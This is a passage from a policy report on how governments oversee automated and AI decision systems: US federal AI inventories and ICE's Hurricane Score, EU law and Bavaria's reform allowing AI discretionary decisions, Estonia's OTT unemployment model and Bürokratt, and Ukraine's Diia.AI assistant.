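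Agencies often differed in whether they added or dropped answers between 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department did not say in 2024 whether its systems used personal information, but in 2025 it answered for every system that required an answer. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs to its Care Assessment Needs Score in 2024. It left the same question blank in 2025, although nothing in the files indicates that the system changed.

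### Leaving the top class

In 2024, agencies classified 272 of the matched uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. In 2025, they listed 228 of these as high-impact and moved the other 44, about one in six, to lower categories. They put 16 of the 44 in the intermediate category of "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which requires a written justification. They listed the other 28 as not high-impact, which requires no justification, and gave no reason for 18 of them. Only 13 uses moved the other way, from neither rights- nor safety-impacting to high-impact.

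Some of the 44 changes may be correct, since an agency could have been overcautious in 2024 or changed how it used the tool. But an outsider can't tell which ones are, and once a use has left the top class, the agency no longer has to answer questions about its impact assessment, monitoring or appeals.

One example is Accurint, a commercial records-search product from LexisNexis that the Justice Department uses. In 2024 the department classified Accurint as rights-impacting but did not say whether it had done an impact assessment. In 2025 the department described the product's outputs in identical words but moved it to the intermediate category, for which the department no longer had to say whether it had done an assessment. It justified the change by saying that Accurint "does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects.

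That could well be true of a search tool, if investigators confirm the results before acting on them. But the department did not say whether they do, and it used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the intermediate category. Agencies across the government gave 109 such justifications, using only 69 different texts.

Agencies sometimes classified the same tool differently. PATTERN scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Within the Justice Department, the Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact in 2025, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

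### The case for reporting less

Agencies usually defend lighter reporting by saying that a tool supports a decision but is not the main basis for it. *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that in January 2026 DHS had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. For most of the 46, DHS said that the tool was not the main basis for a decision. For one matching tool, DHS added that staff could use the results only as investigative leads. Customs and Border Protection defended face matching at airline check-in by saying that travellers could decline it.

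A sensible argument for this is that staff would have less time to examine the dangerous systems if every search tool needed an impact assessment. Under Vought's memorandum, safeguards should also be proportionate to the risk. But a tool that determines which cases officials look at can affect people long before anyone makes a formal decision.

DHS says that ELITE, a tool built by the data company Palantir, is not high-impact because it only produces addresses in a standard format. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites reporting by 404 Media, a technology news site that obtained the user guide, that ELITE shows potential deportation targets on a map, with a score for how reliable each address is. The software therefore helps determine which homes officers visit, although an officer still decides whether to knock. This use seems to fit the presumption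 of high impact better than the exemption.

### The Hurricane Score

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a DHS agency, used the Hurricane Score from February 2019 to estimate whether immigrants under supervision would disappear. This supervision program lets people live in the community while their immigration cases are pending, but ICE tracks them with GPS devices or a phone app that uses face matching and location data. Nearly 200,000 people were enrolled in late 2024 (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024, *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*).

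ICE trained the model on closed cases from the scheme, some of which had ended with the person absconding. The model is a form of regression, which uses several facts about a person to estimate how likely a yes-or-no outcome is. When an officer reviews a case, the officer or an analyst enters what ICE knows about the person, including the number of past violations, the time spent in the scheme and whether the person has a travel document. The model returns a score from 1 to 5, with 5 the highest risk, and the officer may use it when deciding whether to tighten or relax supervision.

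A model like this can reinforce earlier decisions. Someone under strict supervision has more appointments to miss and more rules to break, so starting at a strict level could lead to more violations, a higher score and then stricter supervision. ICE could check for this by comparing people with similar histories who started at different levels. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because DHS's 2025 entry, *Hurricane Score*, gives no error rates.

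DHS classified the Hurricane Score as high-impact in 2025, but its answers about the system changed:

| | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | False positives and bias | False positives only |
| Response to those risks | Error analysis during testing, and monitoring | Officers treat the score as one of many factors |
| Country of origin | Listed as an input | Not listed |
| Contesting a result | A fallback and escalation process exists | No opportunity to appeal |

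DHS did not explain any of these changes. If the model stopped using country of origin, that may have been an improvement, but the department could also have changed only its description of the model. Das and colleagues write that DHS now considered an appeal ruled out by law. But the standard answer DHS chose also covers "operational limitations" and government guidance, so the obstacle may have been practical.

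The department also reported that it had tested the system, assessed its impact and trained its operators. Its chief AI officer carried out the independent review, and the department considered a fail-safe "not applicable". These answers meet the memorandum's reporting requirements but do not show how often the score was wrong.

Hysen defended the Hurricane Score in an October 2024 letter to Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group. He wrote that the score informed people's decisions on detention, deportation and surveillance but did not make them. Paromita Shah, the group's director, argued that people scored as flight risks were more likely to stay in detention, where it is harder to prepare a defence. In December 2024 members of Congress asked DHS to suspend its AI tools, including the Hurricane Score, until proper guidelines were in place (Office of Rep. Grijalva, 2024).

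DHS shut down some other tools around that time, including one that analysed the text of asylum applications, but kept the Hurricane Score, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*. DHS retired the score in a July 2026 update to its inventory. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) quotes Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended. DHS did not reply to FedScoop's questions. Officers had used the score to help make supervision decisions for seven years, and retiring it does not by itself reopen those decisions.

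### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards on their high-impact systems, and they were supposed to stop using any system that fell short. Many were not ready. Using files collected that month, Das and colleagues found that agencies had left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 high-impact systems in operation, or 45% of the total. Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of these. Agencies reported established operator training in only 18% of the entries that required an answer. The Justice Department reported in every entry that training was in progress, and Veterans Affairs also left the training question blank for every system.

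Some of the blanks reflect late reporting. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies about their progress and compared their updated lists:

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Answered the safeguard questions for 90 systems in operation; moved four others back to development or retired them |
| Labor | Reported all safeguards in place; one high-impact system |
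| NASA | Reported compliance for its one high-impact system, but had not finished the monitoring rules or the independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Had not met all the requirements for its one high-impact system in operation |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its high-impact systems in operation as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had not published an updated list |

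Because of the deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs documented systems that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. But an agency could also comply by changing a system's class or status. FedScoop found hardly any waivers, which may mean that reclassification was easier. The Department of Energy reported a waiver for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

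In January, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration agents identify people from a photograph, as high-impact and in use since May 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not completed an impact assessment for the app and had no appeal process. DHS updated its list in late July, nearly four months after the April deadline, and the updated list included most of the missing answers about safeguards. Those answers do not show whether the safeguards had been in place since April.

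Some of the DHS revisions also removed information. ICE moved a tool for reading licence plates back to pilot status, although the department had said it became operational in September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard answers, all of which had been "in progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted answers it had completed. By contrast, DHS raised an airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline and creates no rights for the public, so enforcement depends on OMB.

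### Short-staffed offices

Agencies mostly justify AI by the work it saves. Das and colleagues ran a keyword search on 2,821 answers about expected benefits. About 45% mentioned efficiency, 15% mentioned accuracy or consistency, and only 13 answers mentioned equity or fairness. A keyword search is crude, but missed synonyms can't explain a gap this large.

Some offices said they used AI because they were short of staff. One in the Justice Department wrote that "with limited staff, we use AI to summarize incoming public complaints", and another described itself as "already operating lean". The Department of Agriculture wrote that handling documents manually overburdened employees. It is unclear from these statements whether the Trump administration's job cuts in 2025 caused the shortages.

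Human oversight also takes staff time. An office that uses AI because it has too few people to read complaints may not have enough people to check the AI's summaries either. None of the three questionnaires asked how many employees review a system's output or how long they have for each case.

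## The European Union and Bavaria: how far the law lets machines decide

Two European Union regulations create rights for the people whom agencies score, which the American memorandum on federal AI does not. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes on its own, whether or not the software counts as AI. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that build AI systems and on the authorities that use them. Both regulations leave each member state to decide whether its government may let software make decisions, and in 2026 the German state of Bavaria went further than federal law allows.

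### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person. Public authorities nearly always need the third exception, because an applicant for welfare signs no contract and is hardly free to refuse consent.

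When an organisation bases the decision on a contract or consent, Article 22 itself guarantees that the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the result. When a statute authorises the decision, the legislature has to set the safeguards.

The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap, since an authority could have an official sign whatever the software recommended. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed that gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to turn to for an explanation, because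 the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff almost always follow a score. It is unclear how far it extends, because the case involved one company passing a score to another, and the court did not say how closely a person has to follow the score. It is even less clear whether the reasoning covers scores that only trigger a check, like those for Dutch childcare claims. Months without payment during a check might affect a parent significantly enough, but a request for one payslip probably would not. The Hague judges had left this question open for SyRI.

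In February 2025 the court ruled on what people can find out about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over a formula is not enough, but the company could explain how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

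### One benefits tool under the AI Act

If a town used a machine-learning tool to read applications for housing support and predict who qualifies, the AI Act would class the tool as high-risk, as it does other AI that authorities use to grant, reduce, cancel or reclaim essential benefits. A supplier can avoid this classification by documenting that its tool does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting letters by subject, but not if the tool profiles people, as the housing tool does. Software that only carries out rules written by people is not AI under the Act, so the Act would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging, but Article 22 of the GDPR would have.

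The town's duties begin with the purchase. The supplier must have examined the training data for bias, written technical documentation, built in automatic logs and designed the tool so that a person can oversee it. For a benefits tool, the supplier certifies its own compliance and enters the tool in an EU database. The town may not use the tool if it isn't in the database. If the town builds the tool itself or substantially modifies a bought one, it also takes on the supplier's duties.

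Before the first use, the town must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment describes:

- the process in which staff will use the tool, for how long and how often
- the groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the town will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

A model trained on payroll data might, for example, misjudge tenants with several small jobs, and the town would have to say how staff will notice such errors. The town sends its assessment to the national supervisory authority, which does not have to approve it. It also registers its use of the system in the EU database, with summaries of this assessment and of its data protection assessment. The public sees more than under the American rules, but a summary can leave out unfavorable details.

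Once the tool is running, the town must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must be able to understand the tool's limits, watch for signs that they are relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse a result. A lock like the one on Australia's aged-care tool would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. But the Act does not require a person to approve each decision or spend a minimum time on each case. The town must also monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if a serious risk appears.

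The town must tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If the town refuses someone on the basis of the tool's output, that person can demand a clear explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. This right partly fills the gap left by the word "solely" because it applies even when an official made the decision. It does not create an appeal, so applicants still depend on national procedure to get a refusal changed. Each member state decides whether its regulators can fine public bodies.

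### Later dates, and less disclosure for police and migration

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

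If a supplier put a tool for public authorities on the market before the new start date, supplier and authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the tool's design. A town that installs its housing tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without a fundamental rights assessment, while a town that waits until January 2028 would need one immediately. This creates an odd incentive to buy before the safety rules apply. Article 22 applies to both towns throughout.

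The Act also treats many police, asylum, visa and border tools as high-risk, but makes exceptions for them. Suppliers and authorities register these systems in less detail, in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see. Two trained people must normally confirm a match from remote face recognition, but police and migration authorities are exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Separate rules govern what police tell suspects. The Act does not cover national security, and the EU's own large migration and border databases have until the end of 2030 to comply. A European counterpart of the Hurricane Score would therefore probably have to meet stricter requirements than the American original, but the public would learn less about it.

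### Germany's line around discretion

The federal rule of 2017, which requires a specific legal basis and no discretion, is part of the general procedure act, but tax law and the Social Code, which covers most benefits, have their own rules. Under the Social Code, an authority may fully automate a decision if nothing calls for an official to handle the case, and it must consider relevant facts from the applicant that the software would miss. A German version of the imaginary housing tool would fall under this rule.

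The sixteen states also have their own procedure acts. A draft for Baden-Württemberg, published on the state's consultation website (Beteiligungsportal Baden-Württemberg, 2025), barred automated decisions that involve discretion, as the federal act does. The federal digital ministry is promoting AI agents to relieve understaffed offices. According to *Maschinen sollen Papierkram erledigen*, an article on the digital policy site Netzpolitik, the ministry says a human should always make the final decision. The ministry offered no evidence when asked whether such tools save staff time.

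The Bundestag, the federal parliament, nevertheless loosened procedure in another way in late June 2026. It passed a law that lets authorities, with official approval, depart from procedural rules for a limited time to test new technology. *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, also on Netzpolitik, criticises the law because authorities need not evaluate their tests scientifically or document them publicly. Sabine Fuhrmann, vice-president of the Federal Bar, objected that suspending binding procedural law is normally a matter for parliament.

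### What Bavaria changed

After a cabinet meeting on 19 May 2026, Florian Herrmann, the head of Bavaria's state chancellery, said that a new bill would let AI make discretionary decisions (Deutschlandfunk, 2026, *Pflicht für beglaubigte Kopien abgeschafft*). The government sent the bill, *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), to the state parliament in July. Most of the bill cuts paperwork, for instance by accepting plain copies of documents instead of certified ones.

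Bavaria added two sentences on automation to its Administrative Procedure Act. The first permits fully automatic procedures and the use of AI, "subject to other requirements". The second allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means. Neither the sentences nor the official notes on them mention discretion. Bavaria extended automation to discretionary decisions by leaving out both conditions in the federal rule. According to the notes, the sentences are clarifications, and the constitution or EU law may impose limits.

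The government relies on the existing Bavarian Digital Act for safeguards. Authorities must regularly check that automatic systems are suitable, objective and economical, and must safeguard the use of AI with "suitable" measures of control and legal protection. They can enforce an automated act immediately only if a statute specifically allows it. This safeguard is the most concrete, because under German law a lawsuit generally suspends an administrative act unless a statute or the authority makes it enforceable at once.

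Bavaria's parliament had not yet voted on the law on 2 December, according to the Bavarian broadcaster BR in a report translated as *Алгоритми вместо социални работници* (БНТ, Bulgarian National Television). The Greens and the Social Democrats had proposed amendments to reserve discretionary decisions for people. Parliament then passed the law with the votes of the governing parties, the conservative CSU and the Free Voters, while the Greens, the Social Democrats and the far-right AfD opposed it. The law will allow AI to take discretionary decisions, the news agency dpa reports in Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?*, so the amendments evidently failed.

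### The chancellery's case

The government argues that AI would make some decisions "more efficient, faster and more consistent". Its examples are simple building permits, event approvals and vehicle registrations. It has not yet decided where or when authorities will use the new power. None of the three is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act would not require a fundamental rights assessment or trained overseers for them. The main limits on these decisions are the GDPR and Bavaria's own law.

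Herrmann also made the bolder argument that AI could help with discretionary decisions, because these are often estimates of probability, such as how likely it is that an offender will reoffend, that a child's welfare is at risk or that a situation endangers public order. He added that people's judgement is fallible too. He is right that officials make such estimates, and a model may sometimes make better ones.

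But estimating a danger is only part of the decision. If a youth office concludes that a child is at risk, it still has discretion to choose between support at home, closer supervision and removal. Detlef Rüsch, a social worker at the youth office in Freising, told BR that he once wanted to remove a child after a family visit. His colleague thought the bond between parents and child deserved more weight, and the head of department agreed with her. Rüsch now thinks that was right. The disagreement he describes was about how much weight to give the bond, so a more accurate risk estimate would not have resolved it, though his story cannot show that teams generally decide better than software.

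The example is also a poor guide to the new law, because youth offices work under the federal Social Code and the Bavarian sentences probably do not apply to them.

### The objections

Johannes Becher, a Green member of the state parliament, called the law a blank cheque for AI with unforeseeable consequences. Mario Martini, a law professor at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, objected that child protection law requires a value judgement between competing interests. In his view, a model can find patterns in similar past cases but cannot capture everything that matters in the present one.

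The most precise legal criticism came from the state's administrative judges. Their association, the Verband der Bayerischen Verwaltungsrichter (2026), wrote to the chancellery on 7 July that the change would not even reduce bureaucracy, because the same things would still have to be checked. It doubted that AI based on probabilities could weigh an individual case properly or give the reasons that Bavarian law requires, and warned that judges could not tell which considerations to review.

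When German courts review a discretionary decision, they check whether the authority stayed within its legal limits and used its discretion for the purpose of the law, but they do not replace its choice with their own. Suppose a village asks to play music at its festival until midnight, and the official allows it until eleven because neighbours complained last year. A judge can ask whether the complaints were relevant and whether the official overlooked anything. If a model sets the limit at eleven because most similar festivals got eleven, there may have been no weighing for the judge to examine. A language model could write convincing reasons afterwards, but they may not be the ones that produced the result.

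Herrmann answered that every decision must be open to review and that the technology must therefore document its criteria. That would meet much of the judges' objection, but the two new sentences do not require it, and the Digital Act's call for "suitable" measures is much vaguer. He also compared doubts about AI to opposition to email in government offices thirty years ago. The comparison is weak because email only transmits decisions that officials have made.

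A Green draft for the state of Hesse generally excludes discretionary decisions from full automation but makes an exception where the authority's practice is already settled, according to slides from *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025) by NEGZ, a German network for digital government. If an authority has allowed music until eleven at every comparable festival for years, the duty of equal treatment already restricts its choice, so software that applies this practice removes little discretion. An unusual festival would still go to an official. Australia's disability scheme similarly lists circumstances that lead to a fixed answer. Bavaria's new provisions do not distinguish between settled practice and other cases.

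### What people can do about an automated decision

Herrmann stresses that people can challenge an automated decision in court. Becher replied that this would be an economic stimulus programme for litigation. Many German authorities must reconsider a decision if the person affected objects, but Bavaria has largely abolished that step. According to Abendzeitung's *Richter KI*, a working group of lawyers within the CSU suggested restoring it for automated decisions, so that a human looks at the case before anyone has to sue. The bill as introduced did not include this step.

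Bavaria relies on the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions authorised by statute, which requires the statute to provide suitable protection. People can sue over any administrative act, so that right adds no protection specific to automation. The duty to check systems regularly does add some, but it does not help a person who has just received a wrong decision. A court may well find the protection too weak, though none has yet ruled on the new provisions.

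Austria has also loosened its law, but people there can challenge a decision more easily. In 2026 its lower house voted to let authorities fully automate first-instance decisions. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports that this includes decisions involving discretion. The person affected can object within two weeks without giving reasons, and the objection cancels the decision retroactively. The upper house still had to agree at the time of the report, which Heute called a formality. The ministerial draft, published by Parlament Österreich, justified full automation on grounds of procedural economy. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, promised to confine it to areas fixed in advance, such as fee notices and tax procedures, according to krone.at's *Regierung ebnet Weg für KI in der Verwaltung*.

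epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, had warned in *AVG KI in der Verwaltung* that even specialised AI systems sometimes invent plausible but false results in 17% to 33% of cases. That is a strong argument against letting a language model write decisions, and a weak one against fee notices that fixed rules can calculate. The Austrian objection right protects people in both cases, provided that they notice the error within two weeks.

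### Italy keeps a person responsible

Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 takes the opposite approach to Bavaria's. Public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions, and must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person in charge, who alone remains responsible. They must also make sure that people can find out how the AI works and trace its use. The rule is stricter than the German federal one because it covers every measure in which AI plays a part, whether or not the measure involves discretion.

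Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had set conditions for automated decisions before the 2025 law. In 2019 it ruled on cases brought by teachers after the education ministry's software had posted some of them far from home. It accepted that authorities may use algorithms, even for decisions with some discretion, but required that people be able to understand the algorithms and that an official be able to check, confirm or reject the result. Software that follows fixed rules, as the ministry's did, may not count as AI under the 2025 law, so for such older systems these judgments still matter more than Article 14.

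Under the Italian rule, people know whom to hold responsible. This is less clear under the Austrian law, because automated decisions there will not carry an official's name. The Italian rule does not guarantee that the official has examined anything, however, and Article 14 requires administrations to meet their new duties with existing staff and money.

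## Estonia and Ukraine: AI assistants and automated services in two digital states

Estonia and Ukraine had to rebuild their administrations after leaving the Soviet Union in 1991, and both relied heavily on shared digital services, whereas Germany and Austria are adding automation to administrations much older than computers. In 2001 Estonia introduced X-Road, which lets one authority request a record from another's database, so the state does not need a central copy of everything. Ukraine later adopted Estonian technology for its own data exchange, Trembita, and in 2020 launched Diia, a government portal and app. Diia has about 23 million users, according to *A global case study from Google* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026).

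Estonia has about 1.3 million people, and its small civil service must provide much the same range of services as a large country's. Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, also stresses convenience. In Government Transformation's *Estonia’s CDO on becoming AI-powered*, he says that people don't care which authority deals with their problem and that "the government itself should feel and be as one". Supporters of the Estonian model also cite savings. Tech Monitor reports that digital signatures save the government 2% of GDP a year, though this figure is so large that it probably includes time saved by citizens and firms.

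Ukraine gives two more reasons. The first is to reduce petty corruption, which is also an aim in Telangana. This argument is more convincing for certificates that only restate information in a register, because the software does not have to work out who someone is or what they own.

The second reason is the war. Russia's invasion in 2022 drove millions of people from their homes, often far from the offices that held their papers. According to the East Europe Foundation, which runs a Swiss-Ukrainian programme that helped develop Diia's AI assistant, when a user types that shelling has damaged their house, the assistant directs them to eRestore, the state's service for damaged homes.

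Estonia must follow EU rules, while Ukraine, a candidate for membership, can still choose when to adopt them.

### Bürokratt

Estonia began work on a virtual assistant named Bürokratt in 2020. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site, it was meant to let people use all of the state's roughly 3,000 online services in a single conversation, by voice, text or sign language. So far Bürokratt is a network of linked chatbots on the websites of public authorities. In a University of Tartu thesis on how it is governed, França (2026) describes it as based on large language models.

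According to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Artificial Intelligence*, Bürokratt currently understands everyday Estonian, helps people find information about public services, and passes them to a customer service representative when it cannot help. This is useful, but it is still far from letting people deal with the whole state in a single conversation.

The European Commission's *Bürokratt programme and national virtual assistant platform and ecosystem* set the end of 2025 as the date for an assistant that handles speech and text. The EU is giving €53 million to Bürokratt and a second project that centralises the state's basic IT services. The OECD still lists Bürokratt as active. Its entry attributes the slow progress to the need to set an example in security and data protection, and cites the principle of "measure ten times, cut once". A slow and cautious project at least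 limits the harm a chatbot can do, although a wrong answer about a deadline could still cause someone to lose a benefit.

The Estonian government is still interested in AI. Parliament's supplementary budget for 2026 gave €10.98 million to Eesti.ai, a national programme meant to improve people's AI skills and make the public sector more efficient.

### Predicting long-term unemployment

The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund, which pays benefits and helps people find work, has used a machine-learning model named OTT since 2020. Its advisers had too little time to work out what each person needed. OECD (2021) puts a job mediation counsellor's caseload at 220 to 320 clients, with about 20 minutes of counselling for each. Advisers therefore risked spending time on people who would have found a job anyway and being too late to notice those who would not.

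The Chancellor of Justice's *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (2025) describes how the OTT model works. The Chancellor, Ülle Madise, is an independent official who reviews whether laws comply with the constitution and acts as ombudsman. The fund, the University of Tartu and the software company Nortal built OTT in 2019 from five years of unemployment records. It uses data from the fund and other state databases, and what people write when they register, including where they live, whether they have left prison, whom they care for, and their computer and language skills.

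OTT gives the adviser the probabilities that a person will find work and that they will later become unemployed again. It also lists the ten factors that most affect the person's prospects, whereas staff checking Dutch childcare claims saw no such list.

The adviser uses the prediction to plan meetings and services but makes the final decision. The adviser also has to send feedback on the prediction to the fund's head office. The model contains no health data or other specially protected data, but the adviser can take into account an illness that someone mentions during the interview. Australia's aged-care assessors cannot do this with the score they receive.

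Madise and her staff watched 10 advisers counsel 18 people in two offices in late 2024. They found no breach of fundamental rights and no sign of discrimination. Their observations are good evidence of how advisers use the tool, but 18 conversations are far too few to show whether the model is less accurate for groups such as Russian speakers or former prisoners. The data protection assessment cited in her letter dates from March 2023, about three years after the fund began using OTT.

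Her main criticism concerned transparency. People have a right to know that AI is processing their data, what part it plays and how they can contest decisions based on it. She asked the fund to explain OTT more clearly on its website and recommended including the explanation in the section for jobseekers too. She added that people who know about the model may fill in their applications more carefully.

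### From advice to fewer appointments

A newer version, OTT2, updates its predictions as a person's situation changes, for example when they finish a training course or miss an assigned activity. According to the OECD's *OTT2* (2026), the fund planned to use the new version in a pilot from April 2026 that would end compulsory counselling for the roughly 20% of new jobseekers with the best prospects. Advisers would then have more time for other jobseekers.

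The pilot gives the score a more important role. Madise's conclusion relied on an adviser always making the final decision, and she warned that the fund would have to meet the AI Act's requirements if OTT began to make automated decisions. If the score alone excuses someone from counselling, an adviser might never look at the case. Most people will probably welcome one fewer appointment, but a person the model wrongly ranks among the safest 20% may get help late and will have to realise for themselves that they need it. Canada's model for recalculating unemployment benefit has the same weakness.

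The OECD entry gives the first version an accuracy of over 95%. Its summary lists more than 98% for OTT2, but the text below explains that the fund expects this figure and is testing it in the pilot. Neither figure is much help in judging whom the model misses. If 90 of 100 new jobseekers found work within a year, a program that predicted success for all of them would be 90% accurate but would not identify anyone who needed help. A better test of the pilot would be how many of the people excused from counselling are still out of work a year later.

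The claimed savings are also doubtful. The entry cites an estimate that shortening unemployment by one day would save around 3.8% of annual expenditure. If spending is proportional to time out of work, the average person would be unemployed for only about 26 days, which is hard to believe in a service whose main concern is long-term unemployment.

The fund was more open about its own staff, reporting that newer advisers used the first version more than experienced ones did and that advisers distrusted tools it had developed without them. It therefore involved advisers in designing OTT2 from the start.

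### When Estonian software may decide alone

Estonia first authorised automated decisions one field at a time. In 2019 it did so for tax, environmental fees and unemployment insurance, according to *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (2020). (Estonians use "kratt", the name of a folklore creature that does its master's chores, to mean AI.) The government planned to send parliament a bill by June 2020 amending the Administrative Procedure Act to allow wider use of automated decisions. Parliament did not pass a general rule until six years later.

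Meanwhile, the Supreme Court applied existing law to automation, holding that an automated decision has to meet the same general principles as any other administrative act. The Environmental Board was issuing tens of thousands of permits a year, some within seconds of receiving an application. Some permits concerned a "green network", an area that connects natural habitats. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting it, which left the Board broad discretion, but nobody had programmed the system to consider the area's needs. The court declared these permits unlawful, as Pilving, who chairs its administrative chamber, explains in slides for a talk in Kyiv.

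The 2026 bill originally required a special law before software could make decisions that involved discretion or depended on a vague legal term. The justice ministry came to think this was too strict, because vague terms always need interpretation and the requirement would block automation even where it could work. According to minutes published by the Riigikogu (2026), the Estonian parliament, the constitutional committee then limited the requirement to discretionary decisions. Isamaa, a conservative party, wanted to ban automation for both kinds of decision, with no exception for special laws. The committee rejected this by six votes to one.

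The change affects ordinary cases, such as a law that obliges an agency to waive a late fee if the person had a "good reason". The agency has no discretion, because it must waive the fee once it accepts the reason, but someone still has to judge whether a funeral or a broken laptop is good enough. Under the final wording, software could make that judgement without a special law. German federal law does not allow this. Estonia remains stricter than Bavaria, which no longer requires a special law even when discretion is involved.

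The bill gives people the right to contact a person at the authority and to be heard, and requires the authority to tell them about these rights. The committee also debated whether each automated decision needs an electronic seal, which proves where and when a document originated. The ministry explained that many decisions, such as those on motor vehicle tax, are first stored as database entries and receive a seal only when someone downloads them. The Supreme Court's administrative chamber wanted the law to require the seal, partly because the rules may have changed by the time anyone looks at the document. The committee agreed to this requirement, except where the authority may notify people informally.

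The Riigikogu passed the act by 46 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions. Its stated aims are speed, efficiency and lawfulness, and it requires authorities to tell people why a decision was made about them and how they can challenge it. In February, the University of Tartu's law faculty had warned in *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026) that the bill would affect fundamental rights in ways the government had not examined enough. The faculty also complained that the consultation had fallen in the exam period.

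### Who has read my data?

In her review of 2020–2021, Chancellor of Justice Madise made the broader complaint that Estonia's laws often contain only a small part of the rules on data, while lower regulations set the significant details. She argued that parliament itself must decide what data the state collects about people, how long it keeps the data and what it uses them for. The practice continues with OTT, since a minister's regulation of December 2023 governs its database. Madise cites that regulation in her 2025 letter without objecting to it.

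Estonians can check part of this themselves through the state portal's data tracker, which shows them which public bodies have looked up their records and when. The tracker discourages officials from reading a neighbour's file out of curiosity, because the neighbour can find out and complain. The Indian families whose records Telangana had merged had no comparable tool.

However, the log covers only the registers that have joined it, and it records only access to data. A jobseeker might learn from it that an authority had requested a record, but not what OTT predicted or which ten factors it listed. To find that out, they would have to use their right under data protection law to see their data and have the processing explained. As Madise points out, they first need to know the model exists.

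### Asking Diia.AI for a certificate

Ukraine launched its assistant, Diia.AI, on the Diia portal in September 2025. The President of Ukraine's office called it the first in the world to deliver government services directly in a chat. Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, had explained the idea that May in the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025). He said ChatGPT had changed what people expect, so they now wondered how to use anything that looked different.

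The first service was an income certificate. A user writes "I need a certificate of income", and the document arrives in their account on the portal, according to Fedorov's instructions quoted in *AI assistant launched on Diia portal*. A filter first checks the message for harmful or suspicious content, then a language model identifies the service the user wants. At launch this model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, running on the company's cloud. The OECD reports that a second part of the system runs on local servers inside Diia's own security perimeter, and that data from state registers does not go to the cloud, so the local part presumably fetches the income data and fills in the certificate.

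This division of labour is sensible because the model interprets a sentence, which language models do well, and does not have to calculate anyone's income. If it misunderstands, the user gets the wrong form and can ask again. An error in the tax register, however, would go straight into the certificate with no official there to notice it.

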